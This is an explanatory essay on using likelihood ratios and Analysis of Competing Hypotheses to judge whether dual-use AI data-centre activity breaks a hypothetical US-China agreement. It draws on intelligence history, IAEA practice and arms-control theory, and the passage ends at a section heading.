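# Diagnostic value of evidence when judging the intent behind dual-use AI work

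## How evidence separates one hypothesis from another

Evidence has diagnostic value to the extent that it helps someone choose between competing explanations. Doctors, courts and intelligence services depend on such evidence, and so would any government that wanted to check whether another was keeping an agreement on artificial intelligence. Suppose an analyst finds a new data centre in satellite pictures and has to judge what it is for. The building covers the area of several football fields and has a double fence, guards at the gate and a new power line from the nearest substation. It presumably contains many thousands of the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models.

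Judging the intent behind AI work is hard because AI is dual-use, meaning that the same equipment, and often the same software, can serve civilian and military ends. The same data center can train a model that answers customers' questions or one that plans missile strikes. An agreement between states would presumably forbid some kinds of work and permit the rest, so the analyst has two hypotheses to weigh. The civilian hypothesis is that the effort serves only permitted purposes, and the prohibited hypothesis is that it includes forbidden work. "Civilian" is a slightly loose label, since the rules might well permit much government work and even some military work.

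To judge how strongly the fence and the guards suggest forbidden work, the analyst has to compare how likely they would be at a site doing that work and at a legitimate one. Anyone doing forbidden work would want to keep strangers out, but so would a company that has just filled a building with expensive chips.

### Odds and the likelihood ratio

The comparison has an exact form, which follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new information. It is easiest to state in odds. If the analyst thinks at the outset that there is a 5% chance of prohibited work, then the prior odds of the prohibited against the civilian hypothesis are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the prohibited hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the civilian hypothesis is true. The posterior odds, meaning the odds after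 the analyst has counted the evidence, are then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The derivation starts from Bayes' theorem, by which the new probability of a hypothesis is its old probability times the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. The divisor is the same for both hypotheses, so it cancels when we divide the first hypothesis's new probability by the second's.

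Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds of prohibited work unchanged. A ratio above 1 raises them, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. The diagnostic value of the evidence is how far its ratio is from 1 in either direction.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the world has 2,000 large data centres, of which 100 do prohibited work and 1,900 are civilian. The prior probability that a given site does prohibited work is then 5%. Of the prohibited sites, 95% have a fence, as do 90% of the civilian ones. An analyst finds a leaked purchase order for radio shielding for 30% of the prohibited sites and 1% of the civilian ones. This shielding is a lining that stops eavesdroppers from picking up stray signals outside the building.

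| What the analyst finds | Prohibited sites (of 100) | Civilian sites (of 1,900) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of prohibited work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fence | 95 | 1,710 | 1.06 | 5.3% |
| No fence | 5 | 190 | 0.50 | 2.6% |
| A shielding order | 30 | 19 | 30 | 61% |
| No shielding order | 70 | 1,881 | 0.71 | 3.6% |

The fence raises the probability from 5% to about 5.3%, while the shielding order raises it to about 61%. Yet almost every prohibited site has a fence, and most yield no shielding order. Someone who asked only how well each sign fits the prohibited hypothesis would therefore wrongly rank the fence far above the order.

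The difference depends on how rare a sign is among civilian sites, not on how rare it is overall. If shielding orders turned up for 1% of prohibited sites and 1% of civilian sites, they would be rare but useless as evidence. No probability can exceed 1, so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the probability of the sign under the civilian hypothesis. For the fence, that limit is 1 divided by 0.90, or about 1.11. Even if every prohibited site had a fence, finding one would raise the probability that a site is prohibited only to about 5.5%. For the shielding order, the limit is 100.

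The same rule applies when a sign is absent, though the results are less intuitive. Failing to find a shielding order lowers the probability only to about 3.6%, because 70 of the 100 prohibited sites yield no order either. A missing fence would lower it further, to about 2.6%, even though finding one is nearly worthless to the analyst.

Heuer (1999) argues that missing evidence deserves more attention than it usually gets. His book, *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, is drawn from articles he wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. Its chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* advises analysts who do not see the evidence they expected to ask why. The event may not have happened, but it may also be hard to observe, someone may be concealing it, or nobody may have looked. The chapter applies this to deception. An opponent who deceives well leaves few traces, so finding none is not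 a good reason to rule deception out. Finding none is likely whether the opponent is honest or a competent liar, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

The 61% also needs careful interpretation. The false-alarm rate of a test is the share of innocent cases that it wrongly flags. For the shielding order this is only 1%, but 19 of the 49 sites with an order are still innocent because civilian sites far outnumber prohibited ones. The result is also sensitive to small errors in the analyst's estimate of the false-alarm rate. If 3% of civilian sites have shielding orders instead of 1%, then 57 civilian sites have one, the likelihood ratio falls from 30 to 10, and the probability of prohibited work falls from 61% to about 34%.

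The conclusion also depends on the prior. With a prior of 1%, the same shielding order yields a posterior probability of about 23%; with a prior of 20%, about 88%. Two analysts who trust the other government to different degrees can therefore read the same document and reach very different conclusions without either making a mistake in reasoning. They can still hope to agree on the likelihood ratio, since it does not depend on the prior. This is one practical reason to keep the two separate. How often honest operators buy shielding is much easier to settle than whether the other side is generally trustworthy, because it can be counted.

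### Adding signs together

An analyst usually has more than one sign, and when signs are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose the analyst finds ten signs as weak as the fence, each with a probability of 0.95 under the prohibited hypothesis and 0.90 under the civilian one. Each sign has a likelihood ratio of about 1.056, so the ten together have a ratio of about 1.72, which raises the probability of prohibited work from 5% to about 8%. The analyst would need 63 such signs to match the shielding order.

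That is the favourable case, because it assumes the signs are independent. This means that among prohibited sites, knowing that one sign is present must not change the probability of the next, and the same must hold among civilian sites. Real signs often fail this condition because they have a common cause. A big data centre has a fence, guards, a substation, cooling towers and rows of backup generators because it is big and expensive. The analyst should therefore multiply by the likelihood ratio of each new sign given the signs already counted. Once the fence and the substation are counted, the cooling towers are expected under either hypothesis, so their ratio is close to 1. If all ten signs follow from one fact about the building, the analyst should count that fact once, and the probability stays at about 5.3%.

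The same mistake causes a larger error when the evidence is strong. If two independent signs each have a ratio of 30, their combined ratio is 900, which brings the probability to about 98%. But if the first sign is a leak and the second is a newspaper's retelling of it, the analyst has only one sign, and the probability should stay at 61%.

One of the best-known uses of this kind of sum was in codebreaking. During the Second World War, Alan Turing and his colleagues at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre, had to combine many weak clues about the German navy's Enigma cipher machine. One technique was to slide one intercepted message along another and count the places where the letters matched. Because some letters are much more common in German than others, letters matched about once in 17 places when the alignment was right, compared with about once in 26 when it was wrong. Each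 match therefore had a likelihood ratio of 26 divided by 17, or about 1.5, and each mismatch had a ratio slightly below 1.

Turing scored the clues by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so that he could add scores instead of multiplying ratios, which made a long tally practical by hand. He measured the scores in decibans, with 10 decibans corresponding to a ratio of 10 and 20 decibans to a ratio of 100. I. J. Good, a statistician who worked with Turing, called this logarithm the "weight of evidence" and developed the idea in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950). The analyst's prior odds of 1 to 19 are about minus 12.8 decibans. The shielding order adds 14.8, bringing the total to plus 2, slightly better than even odds. The fence adds 0.23. Good also reported Turing's view that one deciban is about the smallest change in the weight of evidence that human intuition can register.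 If that is right, the fence adds too little to notice, and an analyst who feels more suspicious after seeing it is reacting to something other than its evidential weight.

The codebreakers at Bletchley Park could calculate both probabilities from known letter frequencies. With data centres, an analyst could in principle estimate one of them by counting how many commercial sites have fences or buy shielding, because commercial sites are numerous and many of them are in plain view. The probability of the same evidence under the prohibited hypothesis is much harder to estimate, because nobody has a collection of proven violations of an AI treaty from which to work out how violators behave. Any figure for it has to rest on judgement, analogy with other weapons programmes, or reasoning about what a violator would need. The arithmetic doesn't remove this guesswork, but it does show the analyst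 which guess the conclusion depends on.

### "Consistent with" and the choice of alternative

Officials and commentators often describe a piece of evidence as "consistent with a weapons programme". This means only that the evidence would not be surprising if the programme existed, which is the top half of the likelihood ratio. The fence, the power line, the car park and the roof are all consistent with prohibited work, but a civilian site could have them too. To tell whether the evidence should change anyone's mind, and in which direction, a listener also needs to know how likely it would be if there were no programme. Evidence can fit the prohibited hypothesis quite well and still count against it, if it fits the civilian hypothesis better.

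Heuer gives the example of a patient with a fever. A high temperature is a good reason for a doctor to think the patient is ill, but a poor guide to *which* illness the patient has, because so many illnesses cause one. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out a method for checking each item of evidence against every hypothesis in a table. It notes that analysts commonly discover that most of the evidence for their favourite explanation also fits the other explanations, so it does little to help them choose between them. Where numbers seem worthwhile, the chapter suggests asking how probable the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true.

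The same fever has high diagnostic value when the choice is between illness and health, but low value when the choice is between influenza and malaria. So it makes no sense to call a piece of evidence "highly diagnostic" without naming the alternatives.

In the data centre example, the civilian hypothesis covers more than one kind of site, and a single likelihood ratio can hide large differences between them. Suppose that 1,840 of the 1,900 civilian sites belong to ordinary companies and 60 belong to government bodies that do permitted but confidential work, such as processing tax records. Suppose also that, of the 19 civilian sites with a shielding order, 4 are company sites and 15 are government sites. The order still has a likelihood ratio of 30 against the civilian hypothesis as a whole. Against the company sites alone, the ratio is about 138. Against the permitted government sites, it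 is 0.30 divided by 0.25, or 1.2, so the order is about as weak a piece of evidence there as the fence.

An analyst who forgets the government sites will put the probability of prohibited work at about 88%, when it should be 61%. Suppose instead that governments also own all 100 of the prohibited sites, and that the analyst already knows a ministry owns the building in question. The building is then one of 100 prohibited sites or 60 permitted ones, so the probability of prohibited work is 62.5% before the order comes to light and about 67% afterwards. The order, which looked close to decisive, now adds little because knowing who owns the building already provided most of the same information. When people argue about whether some sign "shows" a weapons programme, they probably often have different innocent explanations in mind and haven't said which.

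### What the United States and China had agreed by late 2026

If the choice of alternatives matters this much, the hypotheses need exact wording, which *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* also requires. The wording of the prohibited hypothesis would have to come from an agreement that lists what its parties may not do. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, had no such agreement in late 2026, although they had agreed to talk.

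The main text is *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), which lists the results of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. Only the seventh item concerns AI. Under it, the two countries set up a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents. The list does not limit what either country may develop, require either to report its data centres, or provide for inspections.

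The American account differs mainly in vocabulary. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text has "AI", and that its fact sheet does not define what would count as an incident. Without a shared definition, if one government stayed silent after an accident, the other would struggle to tell whether it was hiding something or thought the accident did not qualify.

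The US government showed little interest in going further. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wrote that the dialogue must not drift toward global governance. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete with each other, which makes forceful joint action very difficult (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, found no major breakthroughs in the summit's results but cited experts who thought the steps were important because working groups can stop problems from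 escalating.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the United States and China to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, with disputes over AI chips and export controls still open (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The next day, Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed on a principle for military AI: no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

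This last item comes closest to a prohibition and is a good test of the ideas above. Suppose one side let a machine launch an attack without human approval. An outside observer would see the aircraft, the missiles and the damage, but these would look much the same if an officer had pressed a button first, so their likelihood ratios would be close to 1. The suspected government would control the evidence that could distinguish the two cases, such as command logs or the crew's testimony. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work.

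Washington restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, and in the week of the Shenzhen meeting it extended the restrictions to chips that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad. These are American export controls, which the United States can change by itself. They limit what China can buy or rent, but they do not oblige China to refrain from any kind of AI work or the United States to refrain from anything. China therefore breaks no promise by running a data centre full of domestic chips, whatever it trains there.

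Anyone testing the hypothesis that the work is prohibited therefore has to take the rules from published proposals for an agreement. The choice of proposal determines both probabilities in the likelihood ratio, because it decides which of the 2,000 data centres count as doing prohibited work and which don't.

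## The case for sorting signs by how well they separate hypotheses

Whichever proposal's rules apply, most of what an analyst learns about an AI site will fit more than one explanation. Some intelligence practitioners think analysts should therefore check every sign against every explanation. They argue that this will show most signs to be nearly worthless for telling the explanations apart, and that the analyst can then concentrate on the few useful ones.

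Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is the best-known procedure of this kind. It has eight steps and needs only pen and paper. The CIA also tried a more mathematical method, in which analysts assigned numbers to each sign and a formula combined them. Nuclear inspectors instead grade the signs in advance.

### Reading across the table

ACH starts with a list of every reasonable hypothesis, preferably drawn up by a group of people who think differently. Without such a list, according to *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, analysts tend to pick the answer they already suspect, find plenty of evidence that fits it and stop looking. They may reject a hypothesis if evidence contradicts it, but not merely because nothing supports it yet. The chapter's example is India's 1998 nuclear tests. US intelligence had reported no indication that India would test soon. If the analysts had listed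 the hypothesis that India was preparing a test and hiding the preparations, they would have noticed that it also predicts a lack of indications.

The second step is to list the evidence, including the analyst's own assumptions about how the other government behaves, since these often drive the final judgement. The third is to draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side.

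Suppose an agreement lets armed forces use AI for supply and maintenance but forbids them to train systems that attack people without human approval. An analyst has five signs from a large AI site and three hypotheses about it. The site may be purely commercial, it may do military work that the agreement permits, or at least some of its work may be prohibited. The analyst marks each cell with a plus if the sign would have at least a 50% chance of appearing under that hypothesis, and a minus otherwise. The probabilities in brackets are invented, and plain ACH does not use them.

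| Sign | Commercial | Permitted military | Prohibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new high-voltage power line | + (0.95) | + (0.95) | + (0.95) |
| Military officers visit every week | − (0.05) | + (0.80) | + (0.80) |
| Deliveries come only at night | − (0.10) | − (0.40) | + (0.80) |
| Job adverts do not name the employer | − (0.20) | − (0.40) | + (0.80) |
| A university rents time on the machines | + (0.60) | + (0.50) | − (0.02) |

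Heuer tells analysts to read across the rows first, one sign at a time. Reading down the last column first makes the case for prohibited work look strong, because four of the five signs fit it. But the power line fits all three hypotheses equally well, so it has no diagnostic value here. The officers' visits nearly rule out a purely commercial site, but they are just as likely at a permitted military site as at a prohibited one. If the analyst already knows that the army uses the building, the visits don't help determine whether the agreement prohibits the work.

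In the fourth step, the analyst moves the power line from the table to a separate list, so that a colleague can see what the analyst considered. The analyst also rewords the hypotheses at this step. If the officers' visits had been the only useful sign, the analyst would have had to merge the two military hypotheses, because the table would have contained no evidence to distinguish them.

The analyst doesn't read down the columns until the fifth step, and then looks mainly for minuses. Pluses carry little weight because they mean only that a sign is consistent with the hypothesis. The hypothesis with the fewest minuses is probably the most likely one. Prohibited work has one minus, permitted military work has two and commercial work has three, so prohibited work ranks first by this count.

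### Where counting and multiplying disagree

The bracketed probabilities lead to a different ranking. If the signs are independent under each hypothesis, the analyst can multiply the numbers in each column. Without the power line, the products are 0.0006 for the commercial hypothesis, 0.064 for permitted military work and about 0.010 for prohibited work. If the three hypotheses started out equally likely, their probabilities are now about 86% for permitted military work, about 14% for prohibited work and less than 1% for the commercial hypothesis.

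The rankings differ because the count treats every minus the same, however unexpected the sign is. Night deliveries and anonymous job adverts are each twice as likely at a prohibited site as at a permitted military one, so together they favour prohibited work by a factor of 4. The university's rental is 25 times as likely at the permitted site. It therefore outweighs the other two signs combined, even though it adds only one minus to the count and they add two.

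Heuer saw this problem and called the ranking by minuses rough, because some evidence matters more and a single mark cannot express how badly a sign fits. *Extending Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses Method to Support Complex Decision Analysis* (Valtorta, Huhns and colleagues, 2005) takes up his suggestion of using probabilities. It shows how to turn an ACH table into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows link each hypothesis to the signs it would produce and every arrow carries probabilities. In one of its invented cases, about a threat to oil installations, a sign appears 70% of the time if a hypothesis is true and 1% of the time if it is false, neither of which can be read from a plus sign. However, the automatic conversion gives plus cells and minus cells the same placeholder value, which an expert then has to correct.

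Unlike a simple table, a network can also represent signs that depend on each other. If night deliveries and anonymous adverts both follow from one security policy, they count as one sign, and the evidence favours permitted military work over prohibited work by 12.5 to 1, instead of the roughly 6 to 1 that results from counting them separately. Valtorta and colleagues consider the table's limitation particularly serious when analysts must deal with rumours and deception.

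Counting minuses also ignores the prior odds. With the earlier mix of 1,840 company sites, 60 permitted government sites (here all military) and 100 prohibited ones, the probabilities are about 64% for permitted military work, 18% for the commercial hypothesis and 17% for prohibited work. The commercial hypothesis has by far the most minuses, but it is still slightly more probable than prohibited work because commercial sites are so numerous.

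Pope and Jøsang (2005), in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic*, discuss an example of this mistake from Frank Stech and Christopher Elsässer. An analyst detects krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country and infers a uranium enrichment programme. But oil companies also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks, so in a country with many pipelines the gas is fairly likely to be detected even if there is no enrichment programme. Stech and Elsässer thought that ACH encourages this error because it does not make analysts ask how often a sign gives a false alarm. Pope and Jøsang reply that Heuer's wording is loose enough to allow the right comparison, but they agree that ACH should require analysts to consider what they would conclude if a sign were absent.

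The probabilities in the table above look more precise than they are, since nobody knows whether a given one is 0.40 or 0.30. This is the usual argument for using plain marks instead. But an analyst who counts every minus equally is also making a numerical assumption, and usually a worse one. A sensible compromise is to try several sets of numbers and see whether the ranking changes.

This is close to Heuer's sixth step, which is to check how far the conclusion depends on a few items that might be wrong or planted. Here it depends almost entirely on the university's rental. If the government arranged the rental as cover, the chance of seeing it at a prohibited site might be 0.50 instead of 0.02. With equal starting probabilities, the probability of prohibited work would then rise from 14% to about 80%. The analyst can therefore next investigate when the university began renting, what its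 researchers run, and whether they chose the site themselves. The chapter also suggests noting in the table how easily the other side could fake each sign.

The last two steps concern the report to the decision-maker. It should give the likelihood of every hypothesis, because a reader may take "probably" to mean anything from 55% to 85%. It should also name the observations that would change the analyst's mind, which makes them harder to explain away later. Heuer claims that two analysts who disagree can use the table to find which cell they disagree about, but he doesn't promise that the procedure yields the right answer. Whether people who use ACH judge better is a question for experiments.

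### What happened when the CIA tried numbers

CIA researchers began testing explicit probabilities in 1967, and one of the agency's offices used them in regular reports in the mid-1970s. They applied the odds rule by asking analysts only how likely each sign was under each hypothesis, then using the formula to combine the answers. The method was partly a response to experiments at the University of Michigan, in which people reading invented crisis reports drew weaker conclusions than their own assessments of the evidence implied. When their likelihood ratios implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war, they typically gave odds of 2 to 1.

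The first trial replayed the months before the Cuban missile crisis. In 1967 the CIA analyst Zlotnick, in *A Theorem for Prediction*, compared the hypothesis that the Soviet Union would soon ship strategic missiles to Cuba with the hypothesis that it would not. The odds started at 10 to 1 against missiles in January 1962. Each item of evidence then received a likelihood ratio and a reliability rating. Signs of friction between Havana and Moscow, for example, counted slightly against missiles, at 1 to 1.2. Reported boasts that Cuba would become the "buckle" in a belt of bases counted slightly in favour, at 1.5 to 1, but with a reliability of only 0.5.

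By mid-September the odds had shortened from 10 to 1 against to 3 to 1 against, which agreed with the official estimate of the time that missiles were unlikely. By the end of the first week of October they were even. More than eight months of evidence therefore had a combined likelihood ratio of only about 3.3, and the next three weeks of evidence had a ratio of 3. An official watching the figures would have seen the danger growing quickly, but the people who chose the ratios in 1967 knew how the crisis had ended. Zlotnick also found that massive intelligence collection had produced few separate items, so the result depended heavily on the starting odds.

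Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* describes a live test, which avoids hindsight. In August 1969, after months of border tension, some intelligence officers thought the Soviet Union would attack China within weeks. On 30 August, six senior analysts from six CIA offices each estimated the probability of an attack during September. Their answers ranged from 20% to 85%.

Every week the analysts gave a new estimate in the ordinary way and listed the events that had influenced them, such as the absence of a call-up of Soviet reservists. A coordinator merged the lists and removed duplicates. Each analyst then estimated how likely each event was to have really happened, and how likely it would be if an attack was coming and if one was not. A version of Bayes' theorem turned these answers into a second estimate, which was the starting point for the following week.

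No attack came. For five of the six analysts, the calculated probability had always been lower than the intuitive one, so the calculation had done better. It had always been higher for the sixth, who had started at 85%. This is weak evidence that the method forecasts well, because all six sets of estimates concerned the same month and the same outcome, and a method that simply lowered every estimate would have looked even better. Fisk also declined to say that the Bayesian method was generally superior at forecasting.

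He thought it was more definitely useful as an accounting system. Before the trial, analysts who disagreed accused each other of overlooking facts, and nobody could check. Afterwards they could see from the records, for instance, that one analyst had treated the Soviet premier's September visit to Peking as irrelevant while another had taken it as strong evidence against war. They could then argue about that visit instead of trading general impressions.

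Between 1974 and 1976 the CIA's Office of Political Research used the method in three series of reports, on North Vietnam, on the Soviet Union and China, and on the Arab–Israeli conflict. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* gives a typical item of evidence, a remark by the Israeli finance minister that the economy was one of war and scarcity. An analyst might put the chance of such a remark at 0.99 if Israel was planning a major attack on Syria and 0.80 if it was not, which would raise the probability of an attack from 10% to 12%. The remark's weight is a little under one of Turing's decibans, but analysts could add it to the weights of many other items.

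The reports correctly indicated that no major hostilities were coming, and by Schweitzer's account the calculations moved towards this conclusion before the analysts' intuitions did. But none of the feared attacks happened, so the office never learned whether the method would have warned of one. When the office printed analysts' names beside the trend lines in its reports, a few analysts adjusted their numbers to push the result the way they wanted, and the office stopped printing their names on those charts.

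The trials also exposed limits that matter for AI. Schweitzer warned that results become suspect when hypotheses overlap, and one of his examples was a country that develops a purely peaceful nuclear capability. An AI agreement would need wording that puts every site on one side of the line or the other. Evidence also goes out of date. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, pointed out that a government's assurance about its policy is weaker evidence a month later, because governments change their minds. Evidence about a data centre can go out of date much sooner, because its workload can change much faster than a government's policy.

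Zlotnick's most useful example concerns a large country that threatens a small one and then moves troops to the border. The threats have already ruled out the hypothesis that the large country means no harm, so the remaining hypotheses are that it will invade or that it wants to apply extreme pressure without invading. Troop movements are almost as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1, although with hindsight they look like strong evidence of invasion.

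### Detail and the aluminium tubes

Defenders of sorting also argue that dual-use signs can seem ambiguous because analysts often describe them too coarsely. A more exact description can separate hypotheses that a vague one cannot.

Iraq's attempt in 2001 to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes is a good example. Most US intelligence agencies came to believe that the tubes were for gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In 2005 the Robb–Silberman commission, a presidential panel on US intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, concluded that the agencies were wrong and that the tubes were most likely meant for conventional rockets.

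Iraq could have made centrifuge rotors from the alloy, but rocket makers also use it for motor casings. The tubes' dimensions were more informative because they matched those of an 81-millimetre rocket that Iraq already produced, modelled on an Italian design. Experts at the US Department of Energy thought the tubes could be adapted for centrifuges but were poorly suited to them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the alloy is equally likely under either explanation, but that a buyer supplying the rocket factory would order these exact dimensions 90% of the time and a buyer supplying a centrifuge plant 2% of the time. The alloy leaves the odds unchanged, and the dimensions favour rockets by 45 to 1. An analyst who began 70% confident in centrifuges would end at about 5%. But an analyst in a hurry might list both details in a table as one item, "high-strength aluminium tubes", and mark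 it with a plus under both hypotheses.

The commission also criticised the US Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, whose rocket specialists had advised that such tubes were a poor fit for rockets. Analysts who believed this had some reason to treat the alloy as a sign of centrifuges, but they underestimated how likely the same evidence was if the tubes were for rockets. A table would not have corrected the specialists' advice, but it might have led someone to ask for the specifications of the rocket Iraq was already building.

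### Grading signs before they appear

If such details matter, it makes sense to work them out before a crisis. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use, has done this in a reference work called the physical model. Experts from the agency and its member states first drafted it in the late 1990s. *Integrating IAEA's Physical Model with JRC's The Big Table document search tool* (Versino, El Gebaly and colleagues, 2013) describes a set of volumes that follows nuclear material from the mine through enrichment and reactors to waste. For each process, the volumes list the equipment, materials, training, by-products and other traces that might reveal it, including items with ordinary industrial uses.

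Agency staff and consultants grade each sign as strong, medium or weak, depending on how specific it is to the process. The fewer other explanations a sign has, the stronger its grade. In likelihood-ratio terms, the grade mainly reflects how rarely the sign appears when the process is absent. The graders rely on judgement, not on counts of cases.

In *Reorganizing the Physical Model to Enhance Its Value*, Reed and Feldman (2021) proposed adding scores for some things that inspectors need and the grades leave out. One is how necessary a sign is to the process. Manufacturers can make centrifuge rotors from maraging steel, a very strong alloy, or from carbon fibre, so a country with one can do without the other. A sign's absence is most informative when the process cannot run without it, and specificity does not measure that. Another score is relevance to nuclear work in general. Several enrichment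 methods and other steps use uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges spin as a gas, so finding it does little to identify a particular process. An inspector would still always want to know why it was there.

Reed and Feldman also wanted to sort signs by the stage of a project. A machine that winds carbon fibre may point to centrifuge production, but nobody would expect to find one in a working enrichment plant. A single grade cannot account for the project's stage, or for a country's oil pipelines when the sign is krypton.

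The physical model is still the best evidence that an organisation can sort dual-use signs systematically for decades. However, it grades signs by how well they identify a process. Enrichment for a power station and enrichment for a bomb share much of their equipment, so a strong sign of enrichment doesn't show which one the owner intends. The IAEA can often avoid that question because states under its full safeguards must declare their enrichment plants. An undeclared plant is a breach whatever its purpose.

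AI has no accepted equivalent of the IAEA's handbook, partly because no agreement has defined which activities the signs should reveal. The IAEA's experts knew which processes they had to describe. A huge power supply would be a fairly strong sign in a handbook written for a ban on very large training runs, but weak or worse in one written for a ban on autonomous weapons. No international agency has the authority to commission such a handbook, collect confidential details from member states and settle disputes about the grades, either.

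The nuclear experts also had real programmes to study, which AI experts would lack. Versino and colleagues list a companion handbook containing photographs that inspectors took at sites in Iraq. Nuclear technology changes slowly enough for a handbook to last. In 2013, the IAEA's volumes on fuel fabrication and reactors still dated from 1999. AI developers change their chips, training methods and software far more often, so any grades would need frequent revision.

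These obstacles are mostly institutional, and governments could overcome some of them if they wanted to. But AI may not have enough specific signs to fill the "strong" column. Uranium hexafluoride has few uses outside the nuclear industry, whereas companies and armies buy the same AI chips and cooling equipment.

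## The case that dual-use AI gives civilian and prohibited work the same signs

If few signs of AI work are specific to prohibited uses, sorting them more carefully will not help the analyst much. In the extreme case, every visible sign has a likelihood ratio of 1, and no way of weighing or combining the signs can change the odds. Some arms control scholars think AI is close to this case. They attribute the difficulty to the technology and its users' incentives, so they don't expect better analysis to remove it.

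Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, make the mild claim that people can turn many, perhaps most, peaceful AI applications to harmful ends. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) goes much further. It calls civilian and military AI research completely inseparable and concludes that nobody could verify a limit on the military kind. It contrasts AI with nuclear power, where inspectors have something to measure because reactors run on low-enriched uranium and bombs need highly enriched uranium or plutonium. This claim about AI is easy to attack, because a single reliable way to tell the two kinds of work apart would refute it. A more careful argument would be based on what makes civilian and military uses harder to tell apart for some technologies than for others.

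### Distinguishability and integration

Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, yet states have managed to limit the military use of some. To explain why, *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes each technology by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell its military use from its civilian use. Integration is how widely both the armed forces and the civilian economy use it.

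They judge distinguishability by four attributes. The first is physical differences, such as the heavy guns and armour that a battleship has and a cargo ship lacks. The second is whether the military and civilian versions share factories and production methods. The third is where and how states deploy each version, and the fourth is how quickly an owner could convert one into the other, since a slow conversion gives outsiders time to notice. They judge integration by how many different jobs the technology does and how cheap it is to add another unit.

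Low distinguishability means that outsiders need more information to detect a violation. High integration makes it more dangerous to let them collect that information, because an inspector who comes to check one weapon may learn about many others, or about valuable trade secrets. Distinguishability therefore determines the likelihood ratios of the signs visible from outside, and integration determines whether a government can get better evidence by asking to look inside.

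| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| High distinguishability | Few obstacles (long-range rockets since 1970) | Inspections are risky but less necessary (warships, aircraft) |
| Low distinguishability | Inspections are necessary and tolerable (nuclear technology) | Inspections are necessary but too risky (drones, cyber weapons) |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand cell the "dead zone" for arms control. The nuclear cell beside it shows that difficulty distinguishing civilian from military uses doesn't by itself rule out an agreement. Uranium can be enriched for power stations or bombs, but states let inspectors in because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about their tanks, aircraft or other industries.

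To test the theory, the two authors listed every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform since the Industrial Revolution. They checked the list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 and arrived at 24 technologies, which they split into 29 cases because some changed character over time. They rated each case high or low on both properties, then looked at whether attempts at an agreement succeeded and what the negotiators argued about. Five cases fell in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The only agreement to limit any of these was the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no standing system of international verification.

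### Rockets and satellites

Civilian and military long-range rockets became easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch facilities as the missile force, so American analysts could see the sites from orbit but couldn't tell which of the two they served. The United States asked for inspections, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed.

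By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had moved its missiles into hardened underground silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known sites above ground, so American intelligence could tell the two apart. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the superpowers agreed to limit missiles.

Civilian and military spacecraft became harder to tell apart during the 1960s and 1970s. In 1966 American analysts thought the Soviet Union would find it extremely difficult to hide a programme to put bombs in orbit. A decade later both countries were building spacecraft that could approach and dock with a satellite, which is equally useful for repairing it or sabotaging it. When the two governments discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviet side repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans considered the Shuttle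 civilian but struggled to devise a way for the Soviets to check. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections could expose sensitive information about American space systems. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 all failed.

This comparison is useful because both cases involve the same two governments at the same time. In June 1979 they signed a treaty on missiles while making little progress on anti-satellite weapons, so their poor relations cannot explain both results.

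Even so, five cases is a small sample, and the authors rated them knowing how the negotiations had turned out. The rating for rockets is also somewhat circular. Part of the evidence that rockets had become distinguishable is that American intelligence reported being able to distinguish them, which is close to the result the rating is supposed to explain.

### Where AI falls, and who puts it there

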